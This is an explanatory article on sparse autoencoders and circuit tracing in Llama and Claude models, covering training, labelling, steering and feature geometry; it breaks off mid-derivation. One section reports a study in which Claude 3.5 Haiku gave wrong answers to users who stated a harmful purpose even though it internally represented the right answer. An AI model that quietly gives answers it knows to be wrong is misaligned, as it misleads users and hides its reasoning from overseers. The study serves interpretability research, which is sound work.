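# Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing in Llama and Claude models: what transfers and what differs

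## What sparse autoencoders do and why Llama and Claude are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, hoping to split that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the early large-scale work on SAEs used Claude, a family of language models whose internal activity only Anthropic, the developer, can examine. Other researchers then applied the same methods to Llama, a family of models from Meta. Meta publishes the trained parameters, or weights, of its Llama models, so anyone with suitable hardware can study how they work internally.

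### The parts of a transformer

Claude and Llama models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters) and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

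Most layers have two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "she" can include facts about a person named ten words earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each intermediate number is an MLP neuron. Below, "activation" means the whole list of numbers at one place in the model for one token.

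### Why neurons seemed hard to read

Neurons are the obvious parts of a model to study, and researchers examined them one by one in image models in the 2010s. Some had a clear meaning, such as detecting curves, but many did not. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron is active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Larger components are no easier to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), lists evidence that attention heads are also polysemantic and that some representations spread over several layers.

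The leading explanation is superposition. A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A model could therefore give each concept its own direction and store many more concepts than it has dimensions. However, when one concept is present, others whose directions overlap with it also look faintly present. If most concepts are absent from most text, this interference is rare and does little harm.

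Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them at other angles, until all five had a direction. The effect required a nonlinear step that could filter out small amounts of noise, and a purely linear version never showed it. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this would hold in real networks.

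Superposition also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction and the strength of the concept to the length along it. This holds well enough for a lot of practical work, though Sharkey and colleagues cite counterexamples to the claim that *every* concept works this way. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah loosened the definition of a feature so that it may occupy several dimensions, as the days of the week might. Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are so hard to interpret that learned features are needed at all.

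### The autoencoder

Suppose superposition is right. Then the job is to take a large pile of activations and find the directions that built them, along with the few directions present in each one. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning, and it is much older than language models. An SAE is a cheap, approximate way of solving it. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers, it computes

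$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It produces a list $\mathbf{f}$ of $M$ feature values, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions. Those directions are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to make this loss small:

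$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The squared error pushes the autoencoder to copy its input accurately, and the penalty $S$ pushes it to use few features. The number $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The loss doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be readable, but they have to check that separately.

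Three versions of $\sigma$ are in common use:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. The penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the feature values.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought it to language models at OpenAI, and *Llama Scope* (2024) uses it for its dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B.
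- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets for each feature separately. The penalty is the plain count of active features. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced this version for SAEs.

TopK and JumpReLU were developed mainly to avoid shrinkage, a side effect of the L1 penalty that makes feature strengths too small. For example, suppose an activation consists of a single feature at strength 2, and the SAE assigns it strength $f$. The training loss is $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. This is below 2 because the penalty grows with the feature's strength. TopK and JumpReLU separate whether a feature is active from how strong it is. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK with the same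 number of active features.

### A small example

Take activations with only two numbers, and a dictionary of three feature directions: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. All three have length 1. The activation is $(2.2,\,1.6)$, which is one part of the first direction plus two parts of the third:

$$1\cdot(1,0) + 2\cdot(0.6,0.8) = (2.2,\,1.6)$$

A natural way to find out which features are present is to take the dot product of the activation with each direction.

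| Direction | True amount | Dot product | 
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2.6 |

Keeping the two largest values selects the right features, but both values are too high because the feature directions overlap, so each value includes some of the other feature's contribution. Reconstructing from them gives $(3.76,\,2.08)$, which is far from the original vector.

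So the encoder should use different directions from the decoder's. If it measures the first feature with $(1,-0.75)$ and the third with $(0,\,1.25)$, it gets exactly 1 and 2, because each vector tilts away from the competing feature. Bricken and colleagues found in practice that where features had similar directions, training had pushed their encoder weights further apart, which reduced the crosstalk. But this correction can cause other errors. On the activation $(0,1)$, where only the second feature is present, measuring with $(0,\,1.25)$ gives the third feature a value of 1.25. With three features in two dimensions, no single multiplication gets every case right, so training minimizes the error on the combinations that occur in the data.

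The same activation is also exactly 2.2 parts of $(1,0)$ plus 1.6 parts of $(0,1)$. Both decompositions use two features, so counting active features can't distinguish them. The L1 penalty happens to be lower for the true one, whose coefficients total 3 rather than 3.8, but in general it takes many other activations to find which directions recur.

### Measuring a dictionary, and steering with it

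Researchers report two numbers for nearly every SAE. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Variance explained compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no better than the guess. Lowering L0 tends to lower variance explained, so neither number is very informative without the other.

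A more demanding test is to replace the real activation with the copy and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. How good the result looks depends heavily on the comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. Using the copy avoided 98.2% of the damage caused by deleting the activation. But GPT-4 running on the copy predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so the SAE had left out information that GPT-4 was using.

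Researchers still have to test whether a feature's label is accurate. They check specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature is active) and sensitivity (whether the feature is active when the concept is present). Sensitivity is harder to measure because researchers first need a representative sample of text that contains the concept.

Researchers also intervene on the model by steering, which means adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, as it runs. With an SAE, they usually split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, add the error back, and run the later layers on the result. If the output changes in the way the feature's label predicts, the model was probably using that direction and the label is probably roughly right.

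### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Several groups arrived at SAEs at about the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) came out in September, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their work in October. Bricken's team chose a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could yet explain. They trained SAEs on eight billion of its MLP activations and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely.

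One of those features was active on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron matched it closely; the most similar one was active on a mixture of non-English languages. To test whether the typical feature was also easy to interpret, one of the researchers scored samples without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, though the sample was small (162 features and neurons) and had a single rater. Features also scored higher in an automated test, in which Claude wrote explanations and then predicted activity from them.

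Bricken and colleagues tested whether an SAE's features depend on the model or only reflect patterns in the text. They shuffled the model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features it learned stood for single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They also trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting point. The typical feature had a counterpart there with a correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. This was an early sign that features might carry over between models, though these two were very similar.

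Dictionaries of different sizes can also contain different features for the same model, which complicates comparisons between models. With 512 features, the dictionary had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, it had three: one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. This division of one feature into several is called feature splitting.

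It was still unclear whether these methods would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) applied ReLU SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, were trained on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Dead features, meaning those never active over ten million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the next and 65% of the largest, leaving about 12 million features in use in the largest.

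The live features were often abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another was active on many kinds of programming error but not on typos in English prose. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the features with the most effect on the answer included ones for Kobe Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers and California, which roughly match the steps a person would take. When the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery, security holes in code and biological weapons, and adjusting several of these changed Claude's behaviour in the expected direction.

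Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many looked as if they might be. They also compared steering with features to steering with simpler vectors built from one or two example texts. Features did better in five of seven cases, but the researchers had picked cases where feature steering already worked.

They were also sure they had missed many features. Claude could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A concept was more likely to have its own feature if it occurred often in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. With the methods of the time, finding all the features in every layer would have taken more computing power than training Claude did. Two months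 later, in notes from Anthropic, Olah compared the remaining rare features to dark matter and said they might be the majority.

Other limits had less to do with scale. The training text contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Shrinkage distorted the feature values. Some features were probably spread over several layers, so an SAE on one layer could not fully capture them. The same problem affected transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP block's output from its input, which researchers later used to trace circuits. The most awkward limit was that nobody had a list of the true features to check a dictionary against.

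### What open weights change

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the Claude 3 Sonnet study, because the public can send Claude prompts and read its replies but cannot record or change its activations. Templeton and colleagues also withheld the model's size and the units on some graphs, for safety and competitive reasons. Readers can examine the features Anthropic chose to publish but have to trust its account of the rest.

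Outsiders can record any of Llama's activations at any layer, train a dictionary on them, replace the original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, and measure how much worse the model performs. Other groups can repeat the test on the same weights and expose weak results if they get a different answer. Outsiders can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new text) and see what happens to its features. They usually lack a model as capable as the current Claude and the budget for a dictionary of 34 million features.

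The published work on Claude covers Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku (a smaller model whose circuits Anthropic traced), and newer Claude models. Most of the work on Llama uses Llama-3.1-8B, either the base model, which only continues text, or the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to hold conversations. Some uses the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

Comparing results across the two families takes some care because the sparse autoencoders differ as well as the models. The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders used ReLU on one middle layer of a model of undisclosed size, while *Llama Scope* used TopK on an eight-billion-parameter model. If a feature appears in only one model's results, the cause could be the architecture or the training text. It could equally be the number of features in the autoencoder, in which case the two models might not differ at all.

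## Training and labelling sparse autoencoders on Llama

The features in a dictionary depend on the model and on researchers' choices, such as which layer to read and what text to run through the model. *Llama Scope*, released in October 2024 by researchers at Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes, describes in detail how they made these choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Base. That model is old by late-2026 standards, but newer sets of SAEs have kept most of the steps.

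### Choosing a layer and a position

The Fudan team trained dictionaries at four positions in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. They trained ordinary SAEs on the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both blocks have added to it, and they trained a transcoder for the MLP block. For each position they trained one dictionary with 32,768 features (32K), eight times the 4,096 numbers in an activation, and another with 131,072 (128K). That makes 256 dictionaries, of which 64 are transcoders.

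The encoder of a 32K SAE is a matrix of 4,096 by 32,768 numbers, and the decoder is the same size, so the two together have

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32{,}768 = 268{,}435{,}456$$

parameters, or about 268 million. The offsets add only about 37,000. A 128K SAE is four times as large. Across the whole collection the number of features is

$$128 \times 32{,}768 + 128 \times 131{,}072 = 20{,}971{,}520,$$

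about 21 million. All 256 dictionaries together have about 172 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model they describe. The 21 million features don't stand for 21 million concepts, though. The team trained each dictionary separately, so a common concept may well have a feature in dozens of them.

### Collecting and scaling activations

The text came from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The team cut each document to 1,024 tokens, ran it through Llama and recorded the activations. They discarded the activations at the special tokens that mark the start and end of a document. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that start tokens often have very large activations, and that Google's Gemma Scope, a similar collection of sparse autoencoders from 2024, also left them out.

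Storage is the main practical problem. A token of text takes up 2 bytes, but its activation at one position takes up about 8,000. Larger laboratories had saved activations to disk before training, and the Fudan team estimated that doing so would require about two terabytes. They instead alternated between generating activations and training. Llama filled a buffer in memory, the SAE trained on half of it in random order, and Llama refilled it. The random order matters because activations from the same document resemble one another. *Llama Scope* reports that a single A100 graphics processor is enough to train an SAE on a model of this size with this method. But Llama has to produce the same activations again for each new width.

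Activations also differ in length from one place in the model to another, so a learning rate that suits one layer may fail at another. For each place, the team multiplied all the activations by one constant, chosen to make their average length $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$. After training, they built the constant into the SAE's weights, so users can feed in Llama's activations unchanged.

### Changes to TopK training

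*Llama Scope* uses a TopK rule that keeps the 50 features with the largest value times decoder column length. This product measures how much each feature adds to the reconstruction. A feature with value 3 and a column of length 1 contributes 3, while one with value 2 and a column of length 2 contributes 4. OpenAI's original method can rank features by value alone because it resets every column to length 1 after each training step, whereas the Fudan team let the lengths vary. Their version explained at least five percentage points more of the variance than their copy of OpenAI's method, but they suspected a bug in the copy.

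A feature that is never among the top 50 for any token isn't corrected during training, so it can stay permanently unused, or "dead". To prevent this, the Fudan team started with the maximum of 4,096 active features per token and lowered the number to 50 over the first tenth of training. This kept almost all features in use throughout. Without this schedule, features stayed inactive until about a third of the way through training, although the final reconstruction error was the same. OpenAI had added a term to the loss to revive dead features, but the Fudan team found that they didn't need one. They aimed for about 10% of features to be inactive over 100,000 tokens. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had a far higher share of dead features, but it was hundreds of times wider.

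After training, they replaced the top-50 (TopK) rule with a single threshold for all features, set so that 50 would be active on average. This makes it a JumpReLU SAE. Whether a feature is active then depends only on its own value, not on whether 50 others are stronger, and a complicated passage can use more features than a simple one. The change made almost no difference to reconstruction.

### What the dictionaries recovered

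For comparison, the team trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the same activations. On the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, the TopK SAEs cut L0 from about 150 to 50 and reconstructed the activations at least as well. The wider dictionaries did better than the narrower ones at the same L0.

Explained variance at those layers was roughly 0.64 to 0.76, which looks similar to the 65% or more for Claude 3 Sonnet. However, *Llama Scope* defines it as

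$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2}$$

The usual definition divides by the squared distance from the *average* activation, which is smaller on average than the squared length. Suppose the mean squared length is 100, the mean squared distance from the average is 80, and the mean squared error is 25. For the same SAE on the same data, the formula above gives 0.75 and the usual one gives 0.69. We therefore can't tell from the two models' scores which model is easier to reconstruct.

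Putting the reconstruction back into the model is a fairer test. When the team replaced Llama's residual stream at layer 15 with the 128K dictionary's reconstruction, the prediction loss rose by 0.162. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the model gave the correct next token about 15% less probability on average. The dictionaries also worked on text longer than their training examples, with reconstruction error only 12% higher near the end of 8,192-token documents, and on the chat version of the model.

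To see what a wider dictionary adds, the team picked a feature from the 32K dictionary for historical events that had harmed many people, then gathered the features with the most similar directions from that dictionary and two others. All 36 concerned wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events. The 128K dictionary had a feature for Brexit alone, and the closest match in the smaller dictionaries was a general feature for historical movements. The team concluded that wider dictionaries learn new concepts and don't merely combine old ones. That may be right, but the evidence is one cluster the team chose by hand, which doesn't show how many of the extra features are new.

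GPT-4o rated 768 of the features for consistency, and the team checked some by hand. About 10% had no discernible pattern. TopK features scored no better than ReLU ones, so the gain in sparsity hadn't made individual features any clearer. The ratings used only the text on which each feature was most active, where features tend to look most consistent.

### Goodfire's dictionaries for chat

Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, wanted features that could change a chatbot's replies. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE trained at layer 19 of the chat version of Llama-3-8B on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of conversations. SAEs trained on web text also had interesting features, but these transferred less well to chat. Goodfire guessed that many features that control aspects of a reply, such as its style, are active on special tokens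 found only in chats. Mixing chat with web text gave more varied features but also more dead ones, and the features seemed less useful for steering.

Goodfire used ReLU with an L1 penalty, partly for simplicity and partly because TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries seemed to have some features that were active very often. Two identical features at strength ½ incur the same L1 penalty as one at strength 1, so the penalty does not encourage merging them, and the dictionary contained many near-duplicates. Strengthening one copy was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but preventing it often meant turning down several.

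Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (2025) released the weights of two later SAEs. The one for the 8B model reads layer 19 and has an L0 of 91, and the one for the 70B model reads layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. An average token in the 8B model therefore activates nearly twice as many Goodfire features as *Llama Scope* features. Both counts depend on how strongly the trainers pushed for sparsity, so neither is a fact about Llama itself.

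Goodfire also mapped the 70B model's SAE features in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), placing features with similar directions close together. The map had clusters for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, the sounds and spelling of words, and several uses of names. Features for formatting tokens and for text repeated in nearly every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, sat apart from the rest. Goodfire suggested that this might be because activations on special tokens are very large, or because the SAE and the model had memorized the repeated text. It had not checked whether neighbouring features had different effects on the model.

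In one demonstration, Goodfire asked the 70B model about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, the reply was in full pirate style and most of its facts were right. At 1.0, many were wrong, with sizes and speeds converted to nautical units, and by 1.4 every factual claim was false. Claude, which scored the replies for coherence and pirate style, still gave the 1.4 reply a high mark.

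Before releasing the SAEs, Goodfire removed features that it considered harmful. These and the dead features made up about 30% of the 8B dictionary and 3.5% of the 70B one, so Llama may still represent a concept that is missing from either dictionary. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its SAE demo and the API through which developers could use the features. The SAE weights are on Hugging Face, but Goodfire's page for the 8B SAE refers readers to the API's software kit for the labels. Anyone starting now may have to label the features again.

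### Writing and testing labels

Training produces numbered but unnamed features, far too many for people to label by hand. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built an open pipeline that labels them with language models, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers run ten million tokens of text through the model and collect 40 short excerpts on which a given feature is active. They mark the active tokens, list how strongly the feature activates on each one, and ask Llama 3.1 70B Instruct what the excerpts have in common. They estimate that this costs about $200 per million features.

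The choice of excerpts can change the label a lot. One feature (in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B) was most active on the word "buffer", and the labelling model described it as representing things that separate or protect when given only those excerpts. Excerpts from the feature's whole range of activation also included "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the label based on them predicted the feature's activity much better. For another feature, the wider sample produced a vague label about grammar, although the strongest examples were clearly about food. On average, sampling the whole range worked slightly better than using only the strongest examples.

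To test a label, Paulo and colleagues give it to a second model. In *detection*, that model reads excerpts and decides which of them activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Half the excerpts are real examples, so guessing scores about 0.5. The median scores were:

| What the labels described | Fuzzing | Detection |
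|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Llama-3.1-8B residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SAE features, Llama-3.1-8B MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Features of an SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels for SAE features scored far higher than labels for neurons, which barely beat random labels. In a separate test on 100 features, human-written labels scored about the same as Llama's, so using a better labeller might not have helped much.

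A score of 0.83 means less when a label is used to find a concept in ordinary text, where most features are active less than 0.1% of the time. Suppose a label is right 90% of the time on both active and inactive passages, and the feature is active in 100 passages out of 100,000. A search using the label would return 90 of those passages, along with 9,990 where the feature is inactive. Random inactive passages are also easy to rule out. Goodfire ran a harder test of whether labels could be used to distinguish their features from others with similar labels, and reported that they could. Paulo and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a significant fraction of labels fail.

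Testing a label costs much more than writing one. At EleutherAI's prices, labelling all 21 million features in *Llama Scope* would cost about $4,200, and testing each label by detection on 100 excerpts would cost about $123,000.

The scores are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of excerpts, the model writing the labels and the wording of the labels, using two other models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. Detection was the most stable measure and fuzzing was unreliable, although fuzzing had agreed best with human judges in EleutherAI's tests. Average scores barely changed, but the ten best features on one random draw had little reliable overlap with the ten best on another. So the large average gap between features and neurons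 on Llama probably isn't an accident of sampling, but the score of any single feature could be.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Labelling features one at a time assumes that each one means something by itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on concepts that vary continuously. They use "manifold" to mean a curve or curved surface on which a concept's values lie. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed only in a temperature, a date, an age or a colour, and recorded the activations at layer 19. Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-shaped surface. When they moved an activation gradually from one value to the next, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model was using these shapes.

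If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, an SAE could represent every day with the same two features and vary their strengths, because two coordinates are enough to locate a point on a circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*. The SAE could instead *tile* the circle by giving each day its own feature. In a third, intermediate outcome, which they call *dilution*, many overlapping features are active at once and no small group accounts for the whole shape. In an artificial dataset with known shapes, capture was best when the SAE could use about four features per input. When it could use more, capture gradually gave way to dilution.

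They then trained 25 SAEs on layer 19, covering five designs (L1, TopK, JumpReLU and two variants of TopK), two widths and a range of sparsity levels. The main analysis used the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the designs gave compact capture. Rebuilding a shape took many more features than it had dimensions, and individual features covered small stretches of it. When the shape represented calendar years, some features were active once every ten years, matching the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could be accurate without showing that the model arranges years along a helix.

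To find features that belong together, the researchers borrowed the Ising model from physics. They set $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, and fitted

$$\log p(\mathbf{s}) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

The numbers $b_i$ account for how often each feature is active. The number $c_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, and a large value of either sign suggests that they belong to the same shape. For example, Monday and Tuesday features are rarely active together, but they describe the same circle. This method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing. Comparing the directions of features did not recover the known groups. The Fudan team had used directions to find its cluster of disaster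 features, so the team may have missed related features.

The 25 SAEs all used activations from the same layer of the same model, yet individual features matched poorly from one SAE to another. When Bhalla and colleagues compared feature activity only on points from one shape, however, the SAEs agreed closely. Some of the differences between two models' dictionaries could therefore be different ways of dividing the same shape into features. The grouping method is not yet a dependable way to check this, because features that mix several concepts blur the groups, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround.

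### Later open suites

Later open collections covered newer models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for every layer, with dictionaries of up to a million features. During training, they penalized features that were active too often, the problem that had deterred Goodfire from using JumpReLU. They also trained crosscoders on sets of four layers, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. The team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

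Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026) the following May. It covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks. Another group then trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3, using public text instead of Alibaba's private data, and published them in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

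| Suite | Models | Positions | Type | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope* | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual, attention, MLP, transcoder | TopK | Public |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3, base and chat | The same four, plus multi-layer | JumpReLU | Google's own; public prompts for chat |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, mostly base | Residual | TopK | Alibaba's own |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* | Qwen3, chat | Residual, attention, MLP | JumpReLU | Public |

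The Qwen team also used its SAEs to fix faults in the models. When one model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the researchers ranked the active features by strength and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the model replied entirely in English. They then penalized such features during the model's training to make it switch languages less often.

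## What features have shown in Claude since Claude 3 Sonnet

After the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Anthropic trained dictionaries on newer Claude models and used them mostly to explain particular behaviours. Several results come from its *Circuits Updates*, short notes that Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary findings from a lab meeting. Many of the results concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose circuits Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

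### Wrong answers for users who mean harm

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers described a test with 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku got all of them right. When the researchers put a sentence before each question saying that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would score about 50%, and a model that always withheld the right answer would score 0%.

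The harmful context usually didn't change which answer the model represented as true. The researchers checked this with a feature that is active on correct answers in multiple-choice questions. The feature was weaker when the user stated a harmful purpose, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one. So the model usually had the information and didn't use it.

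The researchers traced the failure to attention. An attention block contains several heads. Each head gives every earlier token a score, and brings in more information from tokens with higher scores. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q\,\mathbf{x}_i)\cdot(W_K\,\mathbf{x}_j)$$

The first factor is called the query and the second the key. If each activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions $\mathbf{d}$, with strengths $f_a$ at position $i$ and $g_b$ at position $j$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

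$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\,(W_Q\,\mathbf{d}_a)\cdot(W_K\,\mathbf{d}_b)$$

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a query feature for needing an answer pairs with the correct-answer feature and raises the attention score of the right option. When the user states a harmful purpose, the query side has a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which is active when Claude detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature pairs with features for harmful phrases and lowers the score. In a typical attention head of this kind, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the correct-answer feature, so the right option seems to have lost attention because its text was harmful.

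Invented numbers show how this could change the answer:

| Contribution to the score | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer × need for an answer | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Harmful phrase × refuse and redirect | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Turning down the refusal feature removes the second row. When the researchers did this in Claude, accuracy on the same 129 questions rose to 93%. Turning it down only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well.

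Turning the harm feature down on the right answer did not reliably help, but turning it up on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers. They also found that the refusal feature interacted with the dictionary's reconstruction error, which no feature describes, so their account is incomplete.

The base model scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour came from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers don't know whether post-training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They found a similar interaction involving a feature for users listing medical symptoms, when Claude usually declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor.

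Playing a role can also keep Claude from giving an answer it could give by default. In one example from Anthropic, playing a preschool child strengthened an "I don't know" feature in Claude Haiku.

### Counting characters along a curve

The harm study treats each feature as standing for one thing, but a second study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found features that make more sense as a group. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. If a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42, an eight-letter word won't fit because the space before it also takes up a character. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the count and the width from the text so far.

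The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put new ones in at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. The researchers looked for features that tracked the number of characters in the line, using a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on several layers at once so that the layers share features. Out of 10 million features, ten rose and fell smoothly with the position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Features for later positions covered wider ranges. At most positions two features were active, and their relative strengths gave a finer estimate of the position than either alone.

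The team averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 to see the shape behind these features. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten features sat at intervals along the curve, and reconstructing activations from those features alone reproduced it closely, with a slight kink at each feature. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such a curve is a good compromise, because giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions, while a straight line would not keep the counts distinct enough.

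The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Each has its own curve, and some attention heads rotate one to line up with the other at an offset. A circle gives a simplified picture. Put a count $c$ at angle $\theta c$ and a width $w$ at angle $\theta w$, then rotate the count by a further $\theta\delta$. The dot product of the two is

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(w - c - \delta)\big)$$

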